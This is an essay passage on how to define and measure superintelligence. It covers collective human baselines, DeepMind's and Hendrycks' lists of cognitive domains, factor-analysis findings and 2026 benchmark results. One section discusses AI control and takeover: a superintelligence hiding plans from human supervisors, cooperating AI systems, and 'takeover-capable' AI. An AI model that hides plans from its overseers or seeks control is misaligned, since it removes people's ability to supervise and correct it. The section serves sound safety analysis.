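Other psychologists disputed this. Bates and Gupta (2017), in *Smart Groups of Smart People*, ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. They found no support for the claim about turn-taking. In the same year, Credé and Howardson reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general group factor. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*, pooled 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the factor again, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' skill did.

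The pooled sample is by far the largest, so the factor is probably real. How large a role IQ plays is less certain. Woolley co-authored the 2021 paper, so an analysis by an independent team would be more convincing.

Nobody could calculate humanity's intelligence from either side's findings. If Bates and Gupta are right, a group's score depends mostly on its members' ability, and adding more people of the same ability wouldn't raise it. If Woolley and her colleagues are right, the score depends heavily on how the members work together, and the world's population doesn't work together on anything. A few people doing puzzles for an afternoon are also a poor model of a research field that works on a problem for decades.

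### DeepMind's definition

Genewein and colleagues give the most careful version of a collective standard. They use AGI for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and ASI for one that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They relate both terms to a formal measure of general intelligence, the Legg–Hutter score, but don't use it to set exact thresholds. They define the collective's performance as the best that a large, well-coordinated group could hypothetically achieve if it could recruit from the whole human population. If one brilliant person or a small team would do better than a crowd, an ASI has to outperform that person or team.

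They then describe a minimum for ASI in more concrete terms. The system must reliably outperform a hypothetical group with these resources:

- tens of thousands of well-coordinated people, all at expert level
- ten years to work on a single problem or task
- the technology and "cultural artifacts", such as textbooks, that were available in 2010.

The system should also be faster than the group, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

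The group is about the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation. With 30,000 members, it could spend 300,000 years of expert labour on each task, and the machine would have a year or less to do better. The standard still requires breadth because the machine has to outperform the group on virtually all tasks, so AlphaFold would fail however many biologists it outperformed.

This is far more demanding than Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI", in which an ASI only has to outperform every individual. Genewein and colleagues accept that their definitions leave a lot of room between AGI and ASI. They say that a system at expert level across a broad range of tasks, but no higher, would fall between the two and would arguably also be a form of superintelligence.

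The definition specifies 2010 technology because human ability depends on tools. A team with computers and good textbooks can do things that the same team could not do without them, so the human baseline rises as technology improves. With enough technology, a group could perform any task by building an ASI to do it. No machine could outperform that group, so nothing would count as superintelligent. Fixing the technology at an early date prevents this.

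Genewein and colleagues say their group would not have the means to build an ASI first, but they don't explain why they chose 2010 over, say, 2005. The history of AI suggests 2010 is a reasonable choice. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that set off the modern boom in neural networks, appeared in 2012. In 2020, after a decade of work by a whole research field with steadily improving chips, the leading language model was GPT-3, which was nowhere near AGI. Tens of thousands of experts working on nothing else might have got further, but it's hard to believe they would have reached superintelligence.

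### The "human obsolescence" alternative

Genewein and colleagues considered a different definition, under which a system is an ASI if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They call this "human obsolescence". The definition doesn't have to specify a date, because the people can use whatever technology exists.

Chess shows that the two approaches can give different answers. According to Arbital's history, chess programs always beat people for about ten years before human advice stopped improving their play. A program from 2010 could therefore beat any human opponent and still have benefited from a human partner. If other domains work the same way, a system could outperform people for years before their help stopped being useful.

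The authors rejected the alternative for two reasons. It sets a higher bar, possibly a much higher one if people can use AI to extend their own abilities. They also thought it would encourage the mistaken idea that people would be obsolete in the ordinary sense of the word. Even if people could no longer contribute any useful thinking, someone would still have to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile.

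The first reason depends on what the definition is for. It is less decisive than it looks, because a high bar is a fault only if one wants the term to cover systems below it. The second reason is mostly an objection to the name.

### Testing the definition

The contest that Genewein and colleagues describe is a thought experiment, meant to give "a bit more flavor" to an informal term. Nobody could run it, because a single task would take tens of thousands of experts ten years, and those experts would have to forget everything they had learned since 2010. The definition also requires the machine to win reliably on virtually all tasks.

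The tenfold speed requirement would also be impossible to meet on some tasks. To find out whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years, a superintelligence might design a better trial or find another kind of evidence, but it couldn't make the patients age faster. The requirement makes more sense if it covers only the thinking. Yudkowsky's scale needed a similar exception for tic-tac-toe.

The historical record can sometimes substitute for running the contest. If a research field worked on a problem for decades before 2010 without solving it, that is some evidence of what a large group of experts could have done with the technology of the time. Genewein and colleagues mention one such case, an AI-constructed proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. Many mathematicians had studied these equations without finding a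 proof, so AI did better on that problem than the field had.

Even so, the comparison isn't exact, because 30,000 mathematicians have never worked together full-time on one problem. The comparison also works best in fields like mathematics, which have a list of old, unsolved questions and a reliable way to check answers. There is no comparable list for comforting a grieving friend or judging whether a political coalition will last, so we can't tell from the historical record whether a machine has outperformed organised humanity in virtually all domains.

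### Outdoing any human and outdoing humanity

The best argument for a collective bar is that people rarely face a serious opponent alone. An AI that tried to break into a bank would face a security department, outside specialists and the police, and one that competed with a drug company would face thousands of chemists and decades of records. We couldn't predict who would win just from knowing that the AI was smarter than any individual employee. But if it could outperform any group that people might organise, humanity could no longer expect to keep up with it.

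Some writers on AI safety use the term "overwhelming superintelligence" for a system far smarter than humanity as a whole. They contrast it with a more moderate kind that is smarter than any individual. The difference matters for control because a team of people might be able to supervise a moderate superintelligence by dividing up its work, checking each part and comparing notes, much as a board of directors can oversee a chief executive who is cleverer than any of them. Human supervisors could not reliably notice a plan that an overwhelming superintelligence was hiding, however they were organized.

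Musk reaches a similar conclusion by treating intelligence as a sum. He told Patel that if there were a million times more silicon than biological intelligence, it would be "foolish to assume" that people could stay in control. But a large total isn't enough to make people lose control. A million AI systems that work for rival companies and report on each other are much less of a threat than a million that cooperate, even though both groups have the same total intelligence.

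One weakness of the collective bar as a warning sign is that an AI could become dangerous long before reaching it. Humanity never applies all of its intelligence to one problem, so an AI would only have to outmanoeuvre the people who noticed the threat and organised in time. Dictators have taken over countries without being smarter than the whole population combined. Some people therefore prefer the term "takeover-capable" AI, which describes the danger directly, but whether a system fits it depends on the world's defences as well as the system's abilities.

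The argument about competition also fits poorly with the 2010 baseline. People would compete using the tools of their own time, including other AI systems. A machine might easily beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to a group from 2030 that used slightly weaker AI. DeepMind's definition is good for comparing systems built in different years because its baseline is fixed. Testing whether humanity could still compete would require a baseline of present-day organisations with present-day tools, which is closer to the "human obsolescence" definition that Genewein and colleagues rejected.

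## Which cognitive domains should count?

Besides a human baseline, a definition has to specify what "virtually all domains" covers. Nobody has found a natural way to divide cognition into domains. Mathematics could be one domain or five, and reading a friend's face could count as vision, social understanding or both. The number of domains matters because a system with one serious weakness fails one domain in ten on a short list and perhaps one in eighty on a long one.

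The two most developed lists of cognitive domains date from October 2025 and March 2026. Both were designed to measure progress towards AGI, but the same domains can also define superintelligence if the standard in each is much higher.

### Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory

The older of the two lists draws on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, which psychologists built using factor analysis. Researchers using this method take many people's scores on many mental tests and look for a smaller number of underlying factors that would explain why some scores rise and fall together.

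Suppose psychologists give thousands of people tests of vocabulary, general knowledge and block puzzles. People who do well on one tend to do well on the others, so a single general factor might explain the pattern. Each test has a "loading", which in this simple case is its correlation with the factor. If vocabulary and general knowledge each have a loading of 0.8 and share nothing else, the correlation between them should be 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it is 0.75 instead, the two tests must share something more. The psychologists then add a second factor and have to interpret it, in this case probably as learned knowledge.

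In the 1940s Raymond Cattell separated "fluid" reasoning about new problems from "crystallised" knowledge, and John Horn later added further abilities. John Carroll reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores for a survey published in 1993 and arranged the results in three layers. Kevin McGrew combined the two lines of work into the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes McGrew's version as having the general factor (g) at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. McGrew listed 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and the sense of movement. But *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) lists nine broad abilities and about 70 narrow ones for the same theory, so even CHC doesn't settle how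 many domains there are.

A great deal of data supports the theory, and almost all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals now follow it. The theory's adoption by test makers is weaker support than it sounds, because scores on tests designed to fit a theory are more likely to fit it.

Factor analysis has two limits that matter for AI. It can only find abilities that someone has tested, so tests that leave out bargaining or comforting people won't produce factors for them. It also depends on differences between people. Almost everyone can recognise a cup from any angle, so that ability would hardly contribute to differences in scores, even if a machine would do badly without it.

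### Ten abilities of a well-educated adult

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define AGI as AI that thinks at least as well as a well-educated adult, across at least as wide a range of abilities. McGrew is one of the co-authors. They turn the definition into ten abilities derived from CHC:

| Ability | Example of a task |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete |
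| Reading and writing | find a battery's warranty period in a document |
| Mathematics | solve problems in arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback |
| Working memory | put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order |
| Long-term memory storage | summarise the ending of a story discussed yesterday |
| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts |
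| Visual processing | find a path through a maze |
| Auditory processing | say which of two notes is higher |
| Speed | draw as many circles as possible with a mouse in 20 seconds |

Each ability contributes 10% of a total score, divided among its narrower parts. For example, theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know and want, is part of on-the-spot reasoning and contributes 2% of the total. Compared with McGrew's 16 broad abilities, the list leaves out smell, touch, specialist knowledge and most aspects of movement, and splits long-term memory into two abilities.

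Hendrycks and colleagues specify kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system using the best tests available at the time, so the definition remains usable when one exam leaks into a model's training data. They accept the drawback that two graders can give the same system different scores.

Their choice of CHC has an advantage over a purpose-made list because psychologists developed the theory without AI in mind, so nobody can have designed it to make a chatbot pass or fail. But *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that this independence doesn't extend to decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them and where to set the pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues made those decisions themselves, though they say that other tasks and weights would be reasonable.

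### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* starts from a wider range of evidence, including laboratory experiments, brain imaging, computer models and studies of patients. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that don't show up in healthy people's test scores. The paper cites research from 1980 on people with amnesia, who could learn and retain a new pattern-reading skill though they had trouble remembering facts. Learning skills and learning facts must therefore depend on partly different processes.

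DeepMind's list has eight basic faculties:

- **Perception:** taking in and processing information from the senses.
- **Generation:** producing speech, text, movements or computer actions.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- **Learning:** gaining new knowledge and skills.
- **Memory:** storing and retrieving information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
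- **Metacognition:** knowing about one's own thinking, and monitoring and controlling it.
- **Executive functions:** planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.

Two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. The researchers expect that a system seriously weak in any of the ten could not do some real tasks that most people can.

They propose to measure the faculties in three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system a wide range of tasks aimed at specific abilities. They keep the questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and a third party checks the tasks and the results. Some tasks should be easy for people and hard for AI, and others should test the limits of human ability. Each faculty also needs tasks in several formats, because a system may do well on multiple-choice questions and badly when it has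 to write its own answers.

In the second stage, a large sample of people do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The sample should represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the US. Google DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI" compared systems with people who already had the relevant skill, a standard that an ordinary adult could fail on most tasks. Under the new baseline, an ordinary adult should score near the middle.

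The third stage works out what percentage of the sample the system outperforms on each faculty. The result is a profile with ten percentiles, and the paper distinguishes three patterns:

1. The system is below the human median on at least one faculty, so it will probably struggle with some real tasks.
2. It is above the median on all ten, and so matches at least half of the sample everywhere.
3. It reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, and so matches almost anyone in the sample across the whole cognitive space.

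The researchers considered requiring the system to match the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate. They also want evaluators to report the uncertainty of every score, since an AI can give very different answers when it repeats the same task.

Even the third pattern would not establish superintelligence. In a sample of 1,000 people, about ten could still outperform a system at the 99th percentile. Percentiles also have a ceiling effect, as does Hendrycks and colleagues' score, on which 100% means only that the system is an AGI. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025), which discusses evaluation based on CHC, accepts that this kind of scale measures generality and not superhuman ability. A test for superintelligence could use either list of domains, but it would need much harder tasks and a measure of how far the system outperforms people.

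### Where the two lists disagree

Both lists have ten entries, but they divide up thinking quite differently:

| Domain | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | two abilities, visual and auditory processing | one basic faculty, covering sight, sound and text |
| Communication | reading and writing, plus speech under auditory processing | understanding comes under perception, and producing language under generation |
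| Social understanding | parts of general knowledge, visual processing and on-the-spot reasoning | a composite faculty, social cognition |
| Creativity | no separate entry; partly in fluency of memory retrieval | no separate entry; partly in executive functions, memory and problem solving |
| Mathematics | one whole ability | parts of reasoning and problem solving |
| Metacognition | no separate entry; partly in avoiding invented facts | a basic faculty |

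The biggest practical difference is in how social understanding is scored. Hendrycks and colleagues put empathy under common sense, recognising emotions in faces under visual processing, and theory of mind under reasoning. The parts of the score that include these skills add up to 8% and also cover other skills, so a system with no social understanding could still score at least 92%. DeepMind's profile would clearly show this weakness as a very low percentile on one of ten faculties.

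DeepMind's version is also broader because it includes cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, which require a system to act on its understanding of other people. The Hendrycks list has questions about what someone believes, such as whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can have gone mouldy. A system might answer all of these correctly and still be a poor negotiator. Bostrom's 1998 definition named social skills, so DeepMind's list fits superintelligence better on this point.

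The lists differ almost as much on metacognition. DeepMind divides it into knowledge of one's own abilities and limits, monitoring (such as noticing an error), and control (such as changing strategy in response). The closest item in the Hendrycks list is the test for invented facts, worth 4%. That test catches a system that describes Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, where he never fought, but it doesn't show whether the system can tell which of its answers are unreliable. An AI doing research that nobody can check would badly need that ability, so a list for superintelligence should include it.

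Neither list treats creativity as a domain. DeepMind's researchers doubt that anyone can isolate and measure it objectively. Psychologists commonly say that a creative product has to be both new and good, but people disagree about what is good, especially when the product is unlike anything before it. Being new and good may also just be typical of intelligent work in general. The researchers therefore suggest measuring abilities that contribute to creativity, such as switching between ways of thinking and producing a wide variety of ideas.

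Creativity is easier to test in science than in the arts. DeepMind's list puts "knowledge discovery", the ability to generate new hypotheses, experiments and solutions, under problem solving. Mathematicians can check a new proof even if they could never have found it. There is no similar check for a poem, and a system that produces hundreds of varied but dull ideas could get full marks on a test that measures only the ingredients of creativity. Since Bostrom's definition specifically mentions scientific creativity, leaving artistic creativity out of a test for superintelligence would be a smaller omission than leaving out scientific creativity.

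The two groups also disagree about whether physical abilities should count. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skills and touch because they want to measure a mind, not the quality of its "actuators or sensors". DeepMind counts motor control as a kind of generation. It mentions touch, smell and temperature as possible additions but hasn't worked out the details, since nobody knows how much they matter for intelligence.

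A person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent, which is a good argument for excluding control of the body. But controlling a body takes a lot of computation. Someone who catches a slipping glass has to judge its path and adjust their grip in a fraction of a second, and better motors alone wouldn't enable a robot to do the same. *From Checklists to Clusters* notes that a system could score 95% on a CHC-based test and still be unable to control its movements or find its way around a real building. A reasonable compromise would be to test movement control when a system has a body, perhaps a simulated one, without penalising it for poor hardware.

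Hendrycks and colleagues count speed as a separate ability. DeepMind's researchers want to measure it in every domain but don't list it as a faculty, because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. DeepMind's approach makes more sense for AI, since the same model can run faster on better chips without any change in its reasoning.

Finally, the groups treat tools and other workarounds differently. A model can use a search engine to look up facts it doesn't remember, or keep a huge transcript in its working memory because it can't store anything permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they hide weaknesses. DeepMind's researchers would rather test the whole system, including any built-in tools, because that is what people will use. They judge a system's memory by how well it keeps track of information over time, whether or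 not it works like a brain's.

DeepMind's approach is more sensible for defining superintelligence. If a machine can reliably find and use all the information it has ever been given, it hardly matters whether that information is in its weights or in a file. However, fair comparisons are difficult. If the machine can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures memory, and the people in the sample need internet access too.

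### Domains without good tests

A list of cognitive domains is only useful if the domains on it can be measured. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, the largest gaps in testing are in learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, which are five of the ten faculties. Good tests exist for parts of perception, problem solving and world knowledge, but many of them are public, so models may have seen the answers.

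Metacognition is one of the domains that are hard to test. The obvious method is to ask a model how confident it is, but a model could learn to report well-calibrated percentages (being right about 80% of the time when it says "80%") without using them to decide anything. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, zxsimon suggests making the model bet. Suppose it wins £1 for a right answer, loses £4 for a wrong one and gets nothing if it declines to answer. To maximise its winnings, it should answer only when it is more than 80% sure, because at exactly 80% the expected gain (0.8 × £1) equals the expected loss (0.2 × £4). Its choices then reveal how confident it is, provided it is trying to win as much as possible.

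The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) covers many such methods but finds it unclear when, how and to what extent language models have effective metacognition.

Google DeepMind tried to fill the gaps with a public competition on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests. From 17 March to 16 April 2026, entrants could submit tests for any of the five faculties. The prizes totaled $200,000, with $10,000 for each of the top two entries in each track and four grand prizes of $25,000.

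zxsimon and a partner won a prize in the executive functions track for Turn Bench, a set of simple games. In one, the player needs resources and can either gather them by hand or spend several turns building a farm that produces them. The goal then changes partway through, and the player may have to drop the original plan. One Claude Haiku model spent five days of game time on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake, then decided that it had to finish what it had started. So the model noticed its error but didn't change course, which is the kind of gap between monitoring and control that a question-and-answer exam would miss.

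In another game, the player has to discover which of their three creatures do well against which opponents, and then the rules suddenly reverse. These games were surprisingly hard for some models but easy for all five people who tried them. Five testers are too few for a human baseline, and DeepMind's protocol calls for a large, representative sample. zxsimon also doubts that Turn Bench scores predict how well a model does real work.

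*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same track, a test that asks models to schedule employees' shifts. A program calculates the best possible schedule, and each model gets a score from 0 to 100 for how close it comes. Models' average score fell from 81.5 on small problems to 28.6 on large ones, which had up to 3,360 slots to fill. The test measures planning clearly, but it compares models' schedules with the best possible one rather than with schedules made by people. People would probably also do badly if they had to fill thousands of slots by hand.

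DeepMind announced the results on 1 June. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. The article also repeats complaints from forum users that AI had plainly written another winning entry. It offers no evidence beyond their impressions, and a test written with AI could still be good. But such doubts are a reason for outsiders to verify tests before anyone relies on them, as DeepMind wants.

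Competition entries like these are a starting point for measuring a faculty. To produce percentiles, researchers still have to collect human scores for each test and show that it measures the intended faculty.

Good tests also go out of date quickly. In March 2026, DeepMind's researchers cited the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 as an example of tasks that were easy for people and hard for AI. By December, four teams had passed 85% on its private version, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The best score was 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. DeepMind has since started a second Kaggle contest, which lasts three weeks and offers $50,000 in prizes to people who find simple tasks that leading models still get wrong, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026).

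### Gardner's multiple intelligences

The best-known popular alternative to CHC is the psychologist Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences. In 1983 he proposed that people have seven largely separate intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic, spatial, interpersonal and intrapersonal. He later added an eighth, the naturalist's ability to recognise and classify living things. Gardner relied mostly on evidence other than test scores, including brain injuries that destroy one ability and spare others, and prodigies who are exceptional in only one field.

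Gardner's list gives more room to some domains that the AI lists treat differently. It treats interpersonal intelligence as a separate domain and counts bodily skill fully, and its intrapersonal intelligence overlaps with metacognition. Hendrycks and colleagues mention Gardner's theory when they admit that their own list is not exhaustive.

Psychometricians, who study mental testing, object that the intelligences aren't separate. Beth Visser, Michael Ashton and Philip Vernon tested this in 2006 by giving 200 adults two tests for each of the eight intelligences. Scores on the linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests depended substantially on a general factor, while scores on the musical, bodily and intrapersonal tests depended on it less. Critics say the last three abilities involve the senses, physical skill or personality as well as thinking, so they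 are better described as talents or traits.

Gardner replied that the tests relied too much on language and logic, which would make his intelligences look more closely related than they are. This is a fair worry about some paper tests, but the theory's supporters would need to produce better tests on which scores for the different intelligences are largely independent, and they have had decades to do so. CHC has much better evidence as a claim about how people differ.

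This criticism is weaker when applied to AI. People who are good with words also tend to be good with numbers, but a programmer can build a machine that is very good at one and useless at the other. Gardner's list could still be a useful reminder of what to test, even if he is wrong about people. It would not be enough by itself, because it has no separate category for memory, attention or learning.

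### Do human categories fit machines?

Researchers have also applied factor analysis to AI systems, treating each model as a test-taker. If CHC's categories fit AI, the models' scores should group in a similar way. David Ilić and Gilles Gignac expected to find CHC abilities such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that they instead found one general factor, accounting for 65.6% of the variation in scores, and a second that mixed reading and writing with specialist knowledge.

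*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found an even simpler pattern, in which a single factor explained 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten popular benchmarks. Either AI ability is very general, or the benchmarks all test much the same thing. The paper leans towards the second explanation, criticizes current testing on that basis, and proposes more basic cognitive tasks.

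*CogBattery* (2026) tested 54 models on a more varied set of tasks. The main component explained only 39% of the variation, and sorting the tasks into five cognitive groups gave no reliable improvement. The groups seemed to fit people somewhat better than models in one comparison, but the difference could have been due to chance.

These results don't show that any model is equally good at everything. In CogBattery, the main component correlated at about 0.8 with the logarithm of a model's size. Large models beat small ones at almost every task, so a general factor appears whenever researchers test both together. A model can be better than its predecessors in every domain and still be far better at mathematics than at vision.

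The results do weaken the case for letting one test represent a whole family of abilities, as IQ tests do for people. For AI, the categories are convenient for organising tests, but evaluators have to check the narrow abilities in each category directly.

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) derives a set of skills from AI models' benchmark scores instead of using human categories. This method could reveal real divisions in machine ability that psychologists would not think of, but it can find only skills that existing benchmarks test. The resulting categories may also describe human ability poorly, which would make them awkward for a definition that compares machines with humans.

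The main objection to both AGI lists is that they are modelled on the human mind, so they might count human limits as essential parts of intelligence and leave out abilities that only machines have.

Hendrycks and colleagues reply that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that they set out to define human-level AI. That is a good answer for AGI but a weaker one for superintelligence, which might think very differently from humans. DeepMind's researchers accept that some aspects of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines, and say this is why their list describes what a system can do rather than how it does it.

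DeepMind, for example, includes forgetting as part of memory. Forgetting serves a purpose, though it may look like a human weakness. When a friend moves house, you need to stop sending letters to the old address. A machine could keep the old address forever, as long as it used the new one. If evaluators test only whether the letter goes to the right place, they won't penalize a machine for having a better memory. Some of Hendrycks and colleagues' tasks, such as moving a mouse pointer quickly, are harder to defend this way. A system that can send commands directly to a program doesn't need to move a pointer.

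DeepMind's researchers also concede that their list leaves out abilities that only machines have, such as generating images directly and perceiving the world through LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light. They expect to revise the list as more of these abilities appear. They have already made one exception, counting it as a form of perception when language models take in text directly instead of seeing it on a page. An AGI would have to understand a text at least as well as a person reading it.

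Counting every machine-only ability would make superintelligence easier to reach, because machines beat people in those domains by default. Suppose a system greatly exceeds people in seven of ten human faculties and fails the other three. Adding 90 machine-only domains would mean it exceeds people in 97 out of 100, which sounds like "virtually all", even though the system hasn't improved at anything. A definition of superintelligence should therefore count only domains in which people can compete. Machine-only abilities belong in a separate list, which would still be worth having because nobody could predict those abilities from a system's scores on the ten human faculties.

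## How uneven are AI systems across these domains?

People noticed that AI's abilities were uneven before anyone had scored them domain by domain. The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 paper by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment in which 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and advice on how to prompt it.

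One set of consultants did 18 small tasks, such as thinking of a new shoe and planning how to sell it. Those with GPT-4 finished about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and got quality ratings more than 40% higher than those without it. The other consultants used a spreadsheet and some interviews to advise a company on its brands. GPT-4 tended to miss details in the interviews that changed what the spreadsheet meant. About 84% of the consultants without AI gave the right answer, compared with 60% to 70% of those with it.

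Both jobs were ordinary consulting work, and nothing about them indicated that GPT-4 would help with one and hurt with the other. The experiment measured people using AI, so some of the harm came from consultants trusting a plausible answer. The researchers picked the brand problem because GPT-4 would probably get it wrong, so the result shows that such problems existed in 2023 but not how common they were.

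### The 2025 profiles

Two years later Hendrycks and colleagues scored two models on their ten abilities, each worth 10 points:

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
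| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 could solve calculus problems but couldn't remember a conversation from the day before. It was also uneven within single abilities. In hearing, it got full marks for transcribing speech but none for rhythm. In reasoning, it got full marks for questions about what other people believe but none for working out a hidden sorting rule from feedback.

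The human baseline is stricter than "well-educated adult" suggests. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100 points represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so a typical graduate would presumably also score below 100.

This framework doesn't appear to have newer scores. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues' website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, uses the 2025 figures. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) scores some later models, including GPT-5.1, but on 17 existing benchmarks instead of the ten abilities. GPT-5 is now several generations old. The evidence for late 2026 comes from separate tests, each with its own human baseline or none.

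### Mathematics

AI is furthest above the human level in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published its proof that the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up, the result that Genewein and colleagues cite. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about a century of continuous running time for one agent, compared with a human baseline of a whole field of mathematicians.

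The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies seeing that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a hint about which approach to try, and choosing an approach is a large part of solving a problem like this. In November he and Alpöge released their own proof, which needs no outside force, again with a lot of help from AI.

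The second result concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver is given a list of conditions, each involving up to three yes-or-no variables, and must find values that satisfy all of them or show that none exist. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Better methods than trying them all have existed for decades, but the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the conjecture that the number of steps must still grow exponentially with *n*. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic (2026) reported its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input.

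By refuting the hypothesis, AI overturned a working assumption that many computer scientists had used to argue that other problems were hard. But Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, reports that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. On Arbital's scale, a system whose best work people can still improve is superhuman but not efficient.

These are famous successes, and there is no comparable list of problems that AI tried and failed to solve. So they are better evidence of how difficult a mathematical problem AI can solve than of how often it succeeds.

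### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. To get a human baseline, the ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that participants came to a centre in San Francisco and got one attempt at each game. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Because it excludes people who gave up, the baseline is slightly higher than the median participant's performance.

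Leading models failed badly at first. R&D World reports that all of them scored below 1% when the test came out. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* replayed two models' games and found that they often noticed what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule. They also mistook the games for others in their training data, and sometimes beat a level without learning why they had won. Then the scores changed very quickly:

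| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| at launch | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. So within a few months, AI went from nearly useless at ARC-AGI-3's games to better than the typical person who could finish them.

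Astra's score depended heavily on how much information was kept from one request to the next. Its best score was 62.7% when only its own notes were carried forward, and it scored 99.9% when OpenAI's software also preserved its hidden reasoning. The higher score seems the fairer comparison with people, who keep their train of thought between moves when they take the test, though ARC Prize would like a future AGI to manage with notes alone.

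Unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize accepts this and doesn't claim that Astra is an AGI.

### Long software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's ability at software work by its "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. In March 2025 the best horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new, harder set of tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

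Twenty-seven hours is how long the work would take a person new to the job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises thinking of a recent hire or a freelance contractor rather than someone who already knows the project. Someone who had worked on the code for years might finish the same task in an afternoon.

The time horizon scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation he tried. The horizons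 themselves were less certain, and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the people whose times METR used were consistently faster or slower than others by as much as people usually differ.

Results from everyday work are much less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks for its own staff without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures:

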